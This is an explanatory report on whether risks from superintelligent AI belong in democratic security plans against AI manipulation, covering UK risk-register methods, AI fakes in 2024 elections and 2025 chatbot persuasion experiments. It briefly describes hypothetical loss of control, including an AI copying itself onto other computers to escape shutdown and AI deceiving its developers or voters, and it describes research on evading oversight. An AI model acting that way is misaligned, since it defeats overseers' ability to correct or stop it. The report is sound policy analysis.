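# Superintelligence risk in democratic security policy: why governments disagree on whether it belongs in plans against AI manipulation

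## AI manipulation, superintelligence and the policy meant to protect democracy

Democratic security policy is the part of security policy that protects a country's elections, public debate and democratic institutions. Much of it now concerns artificial intelligence, which makes fake recordings, news sites and public comments cheap to produce. Some policymakers want it to also cover a larger but less certain danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Others think another part of government should handle that danger, or that focusing on it draws attention away from harms already happening.

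*A progressive realist approach to Countering the manipulative use of AI* (2025) makes a concrete version of the proposal: "Take seriously the potential advent of AGI and ASI in long-term strategic planning." Ben Graham Jones, a consultant on election integrity, wrote the brief with Franklin De Vrieze, who works on parliamentary accountability at the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), the UK public body that published it. Most of its recommendations are practical and near-term, such as giving researchers access to platform data, widening sanctions lists and helping civil society groups share what they know about hostile campaigns.

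### What the recommendation rests on

Jones and De Vrieze support it in six sentences. They write that many experts worry that AGI could compromise human autonomy, with ASI as a longer-term threat. One fear is that such systems might develop, by human intention or by accident, destructive capabilities that people could not mitigate or even identify. Another is that those capabilities might concentrate enough power to make democratic processes irrelevant. They grant that analysts disagree about when AGI will arrive. But because AI already outperforms people in many respects, and some analysts think progress is faster than expected, they consider it prudent to treat the risks "with the utmost seriousness".

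This argument from precaution is fairly thin. The passage's endnotes cite an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety (a US nonprofit), an IBM explainer, the annual State of AI report and a 2023 Pew Research Center canvass of experts, but no government threat assessment. Jones and De Vrieze specify travel bans and asset freezes as sanctions and suggest legislation on platform data, but they ask only that AGI be taken seriously and name nothing for a government to do about it.

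Their definition of AGI is also a problem. They describe it as AI that would surpass human abilities "across many domains", but a few lines later they write that current AI has surpassed human competence "in many respects". A planner who took both phrases literally could conclude that AGI already more or less exists.

WFD's web summary of the brief words the recommendation differently. It recommends that policymakers take seriously the "risks associated with" AGI and ASI, but doesn't mention long-term strategic planning. The omission matters because long-term strategic planning suggests a defence review or a national security strategy, while the shorter version could apply just as well to next year's election plan. In the full brief, the recommendation comes straight after one with a much shorter planning horizon, on helping overseas partners before elections. There, Jones and De Vrieze note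 that information operations intensify a month before a vote and again from 72 hours before election day.

Jones and De Vrieze's brief is about "the manipulative use of AI as a deliberate matter of policy". Near the start, they write that they are not primarily concerned with unintentional risks, such as AI systems stating falsehoods by mistake. This is in tension with part of what they fear from AGI, which is that people could lose control of a powerful system without anyone intending it.

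Jones and De Vrieze's method does not fit accidents well either. It works on incentives, by finding out what a hostile actor wants and then making manipulation less attractive through sanctions, blacklists or exposure. Sanctions have no effect on a system that its own developers can no longer stop, although incentives do matter earlier, when competition tempts those developers to skimp on testing. Their word "primarily" does allow for exceptions. The fear about concentrated power fits their subject well enough, since somebody would be choosing to use that power.

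The same fear appears in their list of things that most democratic actors would probably reject or at least question. The list includes social credit scoring, AGI or ASI in the hands of "unaccountable companies or governments", autocratic competitors undermining democratically supervised companies in sensitive technology, and elections going to whoever acquires the most powerful AI for influencing opinion. They cite no survey or vote to show that this consensus exists, though it is plausible. The item on AGI or ASI covers only unaccountable owners. A government could agree with it and still be content with an accountable owner, and the item leaves open whether anyone should build the system at all.

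In a 2024 University of Birmingham post, *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*, De Vrieze had already raised the concern that even without superintelligence, ordinary administrative AI concentrates power by drawing decisions into the executive and weakening the checks that parliaments and courts provide.

None of this is UK government policy. WFD's grant-in-aid, which is public money from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), funded the research. The grant supports democracy work in countries eligible for development aid, according to the FCDO's entry for the *Westminster Foundation for Democracy Grant in Aid*. WFD operates separately from the FCDO, which sponsors it. The brief also carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of WFD, the FCDO or the UK government. A reader could still mistake the brief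 for an official position, because Jones and De Vrieze borrow the label "progressive realism", which the government uses to describe its own foreign policy.

### The 2023 predecessor

Two years earlier, WFD had argued for adding democracy to a discussion of AI safety. The UK held an international AI Safety Summit in November 2023, focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The agenda covered misuse of those models, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of human control over them. Alex Read, a WFD associate, wrote a brief for the summit, *A democratic approach to global AI safety* (2023). The brief proposed adding a sixth objective to the summit's five: to safeguard democratic systems against current and future threats from AI.

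In a chapter of that brief, *How AI might impact democracy*, Read argued that if AI erodes democracy now, societies will also lose the power to control long-term risk from frontier models. Protection against current manipulation is therefore a precondition for handling a future catastrophe. Read was bringing manipulation into a discussion of catastrophic risk, whereas Jones and De Vrieze later did the reverse.

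The practical proposals in the two briefs differ accordingly. Read's brief sorted its recommendations for parliaments into steps for the next year and for the next one to five years, such as training for members, public consultation and specialised committees. None of these steps concerns AGI. Another chapter of the brief, *A democratic vision for AI governance and safety*, suggested that legislators consider licences for companies that build frontier systems and compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities. In a foreword to the brief (2023), written after the summit, WFD's chief executive, Anthony Smith, welcomed the agreements on safety testing but thought that governments still had more to do to protect democratic systems.

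### What the terms mean

AI manipulation is the deliberate use of AI to deceptively or covertly change what people believe or how they vote. For example, Jones and De Vrieze list the use of AI to generate supportive comments to influence Ghana's 2024 election. A party that openly uses a chatbot to draft honest leaflets is not manipulating anyone in this sense. Jones and De Vrieze use the phrase more loosely. Their examples include surveillance in Serbia and Hungary and a facial recognition database built from Zimbabweans' biometric data. These may well be abuses of AI, but they do not in themselves change anyone's mind.

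The European Union uses the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), defines it as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour has to be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and the actors may be states, other groups or their proxies. A 2021 EEAS paper explained that proxies include outlets that a foreign actor covertly finances and controls. For example, an intelligence service might secretly pay a news site to publish false stories about a candidate, in coordination with a network of fake accounts. FIMI does not require AI, and it excludes some AI manipulation, such as a domestic party using AI to fake a recording of its rival.

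AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A single AGI system could do the work of a ministry's lawyers, accountants and programmers as well as the current staff. Governments have not agreed on a test for AGI, and definitions vary. For example, Read wrote that the leading companies aim to build systems that match or exceed people in most cognitive work, a broader requirement than the "many domains" of the 2025 brief.

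Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Read quotes in *Annex A* of the 2023 brief, argues that a good instruction to such a system can end in disaster without any malice. He imagines asking it to cure cancer. Within hours it has read the entire biomedical literature and identified millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because trials on everyone are the quickest way to find a cure.

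Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto other organisations' computers, so that switching off the original would not stop it. Control can also be lost slowly, if an institution hands one decision after another to AI until nobody can take them back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Neither strictly requires superintelligence. A superintelligence might also stay under its owner's control, which is what worries people who fear concentrated power.

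Chin examines six catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and geopolitical risk, but not manipulation. The Center for AI Safety's categories, which Read reproduces, do include it, and they separate people who use AI to spread persuasive propaganda from AI systems that themselves deceive people and manipulate politics. The usual definitions do not clearly cover the second case, which would look like manipulation to a voter even though no person would be using the AI to deceive.

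American documents have needed more careful reading since September 2026, because President Trump's Executive Order 14434 makes "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for AI in general. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (Wiley Rein, 2026) explains that the new term includes the existing statutory definition of AI and that existing statutes remain unchanged for now. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. A federal paper on "Super Intelligence" may therefore be only about ordinary software, such as a program that sorts benefit claims.

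### Who owns each problem

Governments usually make different officials responsible for countering manipulation and for handling advanced AI. Election bodies make rules for campaigns. Jones and De Vrieze give the example of the Philippine election commission, which issued guidelines in 2024 requiring parties to disclose any AI in their campaign materials. Interior ministries deal with threats at home, and in some countries they help run elections. Foreign ministries deal with hostile states. The EU's diplomatic service ties its work on foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) to its external mandate and concentrates on Russia and China, according to the EEAS page *The threat landscape*. Much of this work follows the election calendar.

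AGI and loss of control more often fall to technology ministries and to AI institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. Jones and De Vrieze count the UK, the US, the EU and Japan among those that have set up such institutes. Britain's technology department handled the government's discussion paper on frontier AI for the 2023 summit. The paper covered misuse, societal harms and loss of control, and included a note that it did not represent government policy.

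A new arrangement in the United States breaks this pattern. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the Director of National Intelligence would lead the new body and that its members would include the vice president and the treasury secretary. That puts advanced AI close to the centre of the security establishment. Given the American usage, though, the name alone does not show that the force will work on superintelligence in the ordinary sense.

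The WFD recommendation spans work that is usually divided between agencies. An election commission cannot test a frontier model, and an AI institute has no authority over campaign advertising. An official who resists adding AGI to a manipulation plan may therefore consider the risk serious but think another agency should handle it.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who argue about the recommendation are often arguing about separate questions that depend on different evidence: whether the risk is real, whether it belongs in security policy, or whether it belongs in plans against manipulation.

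Whether the risk is real is mainly a question for AI researchers and forecasters, who have disagreed sharply. Read reported in 2023 that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, denied that any existing model or technique posed a risk of human extinction, even if extrapolated far into the future. The UK government, in a discussion paper that year, acknowledged significant uncertainty and noted that some experts considered some of the risks overstated. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so these statements show how widely experts disagreed at the time but may not reflect their views today.

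A real risk can fall outside security policy. Road accidents kill people every year, but governments generally leave them to transport departments. Before treating a risk as a security matter, officials have to judge that it is grave enough and that intelligence, defence or emergency planning can help. Many governments record such judgments in a risk register, a list of risks with an assessment of how likely and damaging each one is. These risks need not involve hostile intent, since governments also plan for floods and pandemics. An accidental loss of control of a superintelligent AI could therefore qualify, even though it fits badly in a brief about deliberate manipulation.

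Plans against manipulation are a small part of security policy, and governments usually build them around the next election or two. Whether AGI belongs in them depends on practical matters, such as whether the same officials, legal powers and timetable would help with both problems. A government can accept that the risk from superintelligence is real, treat it as a security matter and still keep it out of these plans. It might assign loss of control to its AI institute and national security staff, and leave fake recordings to the election unit. Similarly, someone can believe that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention from present harms and still think the catastrophe is possible.

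Jones and De Vrieze briefly explain why they think the risk from superintelligence is real and serious enough for strategic planning. They say little about why it belongs in the same plan as fake comments and cloned voices. Their closest argument is the worry that elections could go to whoever acquires the most powerful AI for influencing opinion. If AI becomes much more persuasive as its general capabilities grow, then manipulation and superintelligence are to some extent the same problem at different levels of capability, and a shared plan makes sense. If its persuasiveness levels off while its other abilities keep growing, a shared plan needs a different justification.

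## How governments decide which risks enter a security plan

The UK government keeps a classified list of the most serious dangers facing the country, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes an edited version called the National Risk Register. It also publishes its method for choosing and scoring the entries, which makes the UK a good example of how officials decide which dangers to prepare for.

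The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. The register's 95 entries include pandemics, heatwaves and attacks on satellites, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The public version omits some highly sensitive risks, so a risk missing from the register may still be in the classified assessment.

### From proposal to preparation

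The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) describes how officials start by asking departments, the devolved governments, scientists, universities and industry which risks to include. To qualify, a risk must threaten substantial national-level harm to safety, security or critical systems. People outside this consultation can also press for a risk to be considered. In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office, the department behind the register, whether the next edition would include loss of control over AI. Two months later four MPs (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asked the government to release its analysis of several long-running technology risks, including AI.

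Each risk has an owner, usually a department, which estimates how likely and how damaging a "reasonable worst-case scenario" would be. This is the worst version of the risk that is still plausible after officials have discounted the highly unlikely ones. The scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks, and the scenario for a pandemic is that half the population falls ill.

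Whether loss of control enters a security plan would depend largely on which scenarios the drafters discounted. They might set human extinction aside as too unlikely and write about an AI system that spreads through company networks and disrupts services for weeks. Someone who considers extinction a serious possibility would find that scenario far too mild, but it would be enough to put loss of control on the list of risks. The drafters also wouldn't have to settle what counts as AGI. The UK government noted in a 2023 paper on frontier AI that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it, and that a model could be risky without being an AGI.

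The owner then scores likelihood from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2% to 1%, 3 means 1% to 5%, 4 means 5% to 25%, and 5 means anything above 25%. The top band starts so low because every risk on the list is fairly unlikely. Departments assess accidents and natural hazards using data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, they weigh the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability.

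Impact also gets a score, based on seven kinds of harm that include deaths and injuries, economic damage, lost services and harm to international relations. The top score for deaths starts at just over 1,000, and the top score for economic cost starts at tens of billions of pounds. A pandemic already has the highest overall impact score, so a loss of control that killed everyone on Earth could not score higher. People who want governments to plan for superintelligence often argue that the stakes outweigh a small probability, but a five-point scale cannot reflect how far those stakes exceed the threshold for its top score.

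In one scenario added to the UK's National Risk Register in 2026, an attacker installs destructive software in a water company's control systems, and the company can no longer monitor or control its equipment. Recovery could take several months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a "moderate" impact. British intelligence assessments call that likelihood "highly unlikely", yet it is scored four out of five.

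Outside experts and specialists within government review the scores, and each score has a confidence rating based on the quality of the evidence. A lead department then plans for each risk in the classified assessment, according to the UK government's resilience action plan. Much of this planning deals with consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties and lost services, so the same stockpiles and emergency teams can be used after an accident or an attack. If an AI system that nobody could stop brought down the power supply, those preparations would help people cope with the outage even if no official had foreseen the cause, but they would not help anyone regain control of the system.

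Preparing for a particular risk requires dedicated funding, which pandemic preparation has. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) mentions about £1 billion for health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. Those sums belong to a separate biological security strategy from 2023, and the register itself is only a planning tool.

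### Where the UK has put AI

The register covers acute risks, which are events that happen at a definite time and may need an emergency response. Chronic risks, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, are long-running pressures that weaken the economy, national security or people's way of life. The register last included them in 2020, and the Cabinet Office (2023) removed them when it revised its method, to make the document more useful to emergency planners.

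In July 2025 the UK government published a separate document on chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Its 26 risks include artificial intelligence and, as a separate entry, disinformation and misinformation. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, left out likelihood scores because they considered such scores less effective for long-lasting pressures that affect whole systems. Instead, they describe the current evidence on each risk, what makes the country vulnerable, how the risk might develop and how it could interact with others.

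The UK government also suggests that organisations use the analysis in workshops, where they combine several chronic risks in a short scenario and follow it from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond. In its example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, firms look for more security staff, and a skills shortage leaves many firms exposed. The workshop advice could either discourage or encourage discussion of superintelligence. It warns against dwelling on utopian or dystopian futures, but it also recommends an opening exercise in which nobody may reject an idea as too improbable.

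The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered the MP's question about loss of control on 25 February 2026. He said in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis also covers it. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has its own AI risk register, which spans national security, defence, the economy and society and includes loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis gave no scores or details for those scenarios. He did not say whether they would enter the national register, only that the government keeps all its risks under review.

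The risk of losing control over advanced AI has still attracted some research funding. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in an answer also headed *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote in March that many experts take this risk seriously. He pointed to research by the AI Security Institute, the UK's public body for testing advanced models, and to a consortium that is distributing up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. The 2025 register has no published entry for loss of control, so a risk can evidently attract research funding without one, but such funding is not an emergency plan.

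In July, the UK government added interference in the democratic process to the register as one of seven new risks. The description that Infosecurity Magazine quotes covers attacks on election infrastructure, a deteriorating online information space, intimidation of candidates or voters, and leaks of hacked material, along with foreign involvement in any of these. A fake recording of a candidate could easily fit this description. In its guide, the government does not name loss of control among the additions and still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk.

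Classifying loss of control as a chronic risk works for a gradual loss, but less well for a sudden one, which would happen at a definite time and need an emergency response. Under the government's own definition, a sudden loss is an acute risk. Officials could reasonably list the two separately, much as they already list disinformation as a chronic risk and democratic interference as an acute one.

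### What the time period does to a score

The UK assesses the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of all other risks over five. The government says it uses the shorter period because malicious threats change quickly. Until the 2023 revision, it assessed all risks over two years, according to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*.

A two-year period suits manipulation fairly well, because some part of the UK usually votes within that time and officials can study recent campaigns to judge what a hostile state wants and can do. It is harder to choose a period for loss of control. An accident would presumably get five years, while the deliberate release of a system built to resist shutdown would get two. But an AI system might also deceive its developers without anyone intending it. That could look very much like an attack, yet officials would have no human attacker whose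 intentions they could assess.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the period matters. Suppose one event has a steady 1% chance each year. A second event cannot happen for three years, perhaps because the technology does not exist yet, and then has a 2% chance each year. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of at least one occurrence in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the second event, *n* counts only the years after the third. The scores in the table use the UK's likelihood bands, although the UK does not score risks over a twenty-year period.

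| Period | Steady 1% a year | Zero for three years, then 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 2% (score 3) | 0% (score 1, if listed at all) |
| Five years | 4.9% (score 3) | about 4% (score 3) |
| Twenty years | 18% (score 4) | about 29% (score 5) |

The second event has a negligible chance of happening within two years, but over twenty years it is more likely than the first. A government that plans two years ahead could therefore leave it out of its risk register while one that plans twenty years ahead puts it near the top, even if they agree completely about the facts.

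Since 2025 the UK has been able to update its assessments as often as it needs to, so a risk missed because the assessment period is short can still be picked up later. In the example, once the three quiet years had passed, the second event would have a 9.6% chance over the next five years and would score 4. Whether that is soon enough depends on how long preparation takes. The government published its biological security strategy in 2023 and expects to meet the medium-term commitments by 2028. If defences against loss of control took as long to build, a country that waited for the score to rise would be exposed for about five years. The example also assumes that everyone knows when the danger begins. Nobody knows this for AI, so officials would have to notice the change as it happened.

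### Two years and ten years in a real ranking

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* shows a similar contrast in survey answers. Respondents assessed 33 global risks over the next two years and the next ten. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second over two years and fourth over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" rose from 30th over two years to fifth over ten, which the Forum calls the sharpest rise of any risk on the list.

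Someone planning from the two-year list would work on disinformation and pay almost no attention to AI as a risk in its own right, although the two appear next to each other on the ten-year list.

Respondents ranked these risks by severity, not likelihood, so the arithmetic in the made-up example does not by itself explain the jump. They may expect the harm from AI to be worse later, whatever its probability. The category is also broad enough to include lost jobs or biased decisions, so a high rank is weak evidence of concern about superintelligence in particular.

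The World Economic Forum suggests that AI risks may rank only 30th in the short term because respondents see them as still fairly distant, or because respondents treat them as part of more current risks such as disinformation and armed conflict. If the second explanation is right, the low rank partly reflects how the Forum drew its categories, and concern about AI is already contributing to disinformation's second-place rank.

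Britain's register treats AI similarly. At every update, the owners of acute risks have to show how chronic risks such as AI affect theirs, and the guide gives the example of AI making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. This works for manipulation because AI worsens a familiar problem that already has an entry. An AI system that nobody can shut down doesn't clearly fit under any entry. The closest may be "digital resilience failure", but the government based that entry on the global IT outage of July 2024, which didn't involve a system resisting attempts to fix it.

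### Scoring something that has never happened

Officials can estimate the chance of a flood partly by counting past floods. They have no past cases of people losing control of a superintelligent AI, so a score would have to depend heavily on expert judgment, and experts disagree widely. In 2023, Read reported Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, which would score 4 on the UK scale, and François Chollet's denial that existing models pose any extinction risk, which would score 1. The Government Office for Science wrote that year that many experts saw a "very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised", according to TechRound.

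Even converting the estimates to a score is doubtful. Amodei's estimate had no time limit, while the register requires the chance within a fixed number of years. A more basic problem is that these percentages are degrees of belief, not frequencies. A hydrologist can base a river's 1% yearly chance of flooding on records of water levels, but a forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance has no set of similar cases to check it against. Averaging the experts' estimates would produce a single figure but add no evidence.

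The UK government's risk register already includes events without precedent. One is "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified yet, which the government rates as 5% to 25% likely and gives the highest impact score. The register also lists a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies, although no nuclear war has ever started by mistake. Flood records can also mislead. Professional Security points out that in some places a flood once expected every hundred years now comes every three.

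The Disease X example is a good reply to anyone who would exclude loss of control simply because it has never happened, but it is less help in estimating the risk. Epidemiologists can use earlier pandemics to judge how often they occur and how fast a new infection might spread, whereas loss of control over a highly capable AI has no comparably close precedent.

Britain's experience with pandemics also shows the danger of relying on the nearest precedent or on a place in the risk register. Before 2023, the government based its pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness, assuming that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. It had long considered a pandemic one of the most serious risks facing the country, yet it concedes in its resilience action plan that it was not as prepared for COVID-19 as it should have been.

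The method for malicious risks may suit loss of control better, because it breaks likelihood into parts that officials can study separately. The AI Security Institute already researches whether models are developing capabilities that could help them evade human control, and how prone they are to act against their developers' aims. These correspond roughly to an attacker's capability and intent. The third part, vulnerability, would depend on the quality of the safeguards around the model. The score would still involve a lot of judgment, but officials could update it as test results came in, and critics could see which part they disagreed with.

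Planners can also prepare for a risk without scoring it. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures because officials considered the course of AI highly uncertain. They range from slower progress than expected to a take-off that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks", according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A department can test its policies against all five without deciding which is most likely. But the scenarios lack the scores that make floods and pandemics comparable, so a department cannot use them to show the Treasury that loss of control deserves money more than flood defences do.

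## What AI has done to elections and how well it persuades

Officials can draw on past cases to assess manipulation, but they have none for loss of control. Those who want plans to concentrate on present harms can point to fake recordings and networks of fake accounts, while those who want plans to cover superintelligence too can point to how much better AI has become at changing minds.

The evidence covers three things that are easy to confuse: how often AI content appears in a campaign, whether it changes votes, and whether it lowers people's trust in what they see. A fake video can reach millions of people without changing how they vote, and even a few fakes in a campaign can leave voters unsure which recordings are real.

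### What researchers counted in 2024

A security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, followed several elections in June and July 2024. It confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in the UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). TechInformed reported that the centre had found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023 in an earlier report.

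In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, the lead researcher, Stockwell, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the centre had monitored open sources for reports of AI in the UK campaign. That method catches fakes that spread widely and that somebody recognised as AI. The 16 cases are a minimum, because the method would miss fakes in private message groups, fakes that fooled everyone, and large numbers of small posts that never went viral.

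Stockwell reported no conclusive evidence that AI disinformation had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. His reasons were that there was little of it compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. The IET worded the finding more strongly, writing that AI fakes "did not meaningfully impact" the results. A count of viral posts can't establish this stronger claim, because it doesn't compare voters who saw the fakes with similar voters who didn't. But with so few cases, a large effect is unlikely.

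Much of the material was also amateurish. Most of the viral AI fakes in the UK came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling, according to The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), an article from the same Turing centre. Networks of automated accounts mostly used an older trick, flooding posts with fake comments to make a position look popular. A Russian-linked operation called CopyCop used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to suit its aims. Many of the articles still contained the operators' instructions to the chatbot, and few readers engaged with them, though Russian media influencers spread some of this material to tens of thousands of users.

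More serious attempts happened elsewhere. In January 2024, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. Deepfake videos also circulated before Taiwan's election that month, and Microsoft called the China-based operation behind them the first confirmed case of a state using AI-made material to influence a foreign election. *AI-pocalypse*, Carr and Köhler's analysis for the Munich Security Conference, notes that people quickly exposed both deceptions.

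The evidence on trust is thinner. Stockwell found voters who could not tell whether election material was authentic. He also described a candidate whose profile picture looked edited with AI, which led to false rumours that the candidate did not exist and then to online abuse. In the United States, the research group ISD studied posts about AI and the election that did not mention a particular piece of content. In 44% of them, according to its report *Disconnected from reality*, users accused a candidate, party or group of voters of systematically using AI to deceive. Some users dismissed authentic material as fake for this reason. The posts show that some people have this suspicion, but people who post about AI fakes are not typical voters, and nobody can say how much trust has fallen without a measurement from before the fakes appeared.

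Pornographic deepfakes of female politicians in the UK caused a harm that none of the three measures captures. Many of the women said the deepfakes distressed them. Stockwell warned that more such cases could discourage women from standing for office, which would damage an election before campaigning began.

### Romania's annulled election

In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election over allegations of foreign interference. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, had unexpectedly come first. *Undermining democracy* (2024), a report by BROD's research network, described TikTok as the main channel for the alleged interference.

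The evidence that accounts were acting together is fairly strong. One of five intelligence files declassified by President Klaus Iohannis described 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had been mostly dormant since. Operators appear to have coordinated the posts through a Telegram channel, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next*. TikTok separately reported deleting a network of 27,217 accounts that promoted Georgescu and a political party, AUR. The investigative outlet VSquare reported that a seller of fake engagement ran the network. Its accounts had 70,800 followers in total, fewer than three each on average, so they probably did more to make videos look popular than to reach voters directly.

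It is less clear who was behind the campaign. ZNetwork's opinion piece *Romanians told to vote better* argues that the authorities did not show that there was foreign interference or collusion with Georgescu. It also compares the €380,000 that influencers allegedly received to promote him with the €11 million that his rival Marcel Ciolacu spent on campaigning. The comparison isn't decisive, since fake engagement is attractive because it is cheap. But neither the number of accounts nor the amount of money shows how many votes the campaign changed.

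None of these findings is about generative AI. People could reactivate dormant accounts, pay influencers and send instructions over Telegram long before chatbots existed. The operators may have used AI to write comments or make videos, but the evidence of coordination doesn't show that they did. TikTok's recommendation algorithm is a form of AI and may well have spread the videos further. But manipulating a ranking system is a different problem from faking a candidate's voice, and a rule requiring labels on AI content would not have addressed it. The Romanian case is a useful precedent for officials planning against coordinated accounts, but it offers little support for claims about what AI can do to an election.

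### The experiments of December 2025

Counting fakes cannot isolate the effect of a message, so researchers have turned to experiments. *Nature* and *Science* each published a large set in December 2025. In both sets, people rated their views, talked with a chatbot that tried to change those views, and then rated them again.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI persuades voters in actual elections, using models that included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. According to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In conversations about policy, a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Kamala Harris voters 2.3 points toward him on a 100-point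 scale. One arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that this was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising in the previous two presidential elections.

The effects were about three times larger among more than 1,500 voters in Canada and more than 2,100 in Poland, perhaps because Americans already had firm views about Trump and Harris. When the team stopped the chatbots from using facts and data, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025) noted in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both sets of experiments, that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

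*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied opinions on policies instead of candidates. Nearly 77,000 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's agreement by an average of 9.4 points, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

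AI seems to persuade people more through conversation than through a single message. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more, according to a later manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The results may differ partly because of sample size, since detecting a gap of three or four points takes many participants. Both teams found little benefit in tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared would be AI's main advantage. In the UK experiments, tailoring added less than half a point.

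These experiments also bear on whether manipulation and superintelligence are the same problem at different levels of capability. Persuasiveness rose with scale, but training after the initial stage mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power as the leading models of the time would be only 1.6 points more persuasive, and one with a hundred times as much only 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different later training.

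The researchers also made a small open model more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, the small model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked one. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could do the same, so a government that monitored only the largest models would miss some of the most persuasive ones.

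### Why persuasive models made more false claims

In the UK experiments, the most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values did less well. But the models became less accurate as they made more claims. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the facts instruction and 78% under the others.

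Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that a campaign combining every feature that made a model more persuasive would shift opinion by about 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. The AI would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

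The false claims don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People respond to the number of claims, and a model that produces many of them quickly gets more of them wrong. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasion isn't inevitable, because training a model to imitate successful conversations made it more accurate without making it more or less persuasive.

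Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Voters can therefore receive false information even when an operator does not intend to deceive them, which is a problem for Jones and De Vrieze's focus on deliberate misuse.

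### Newer models against expert persuaders

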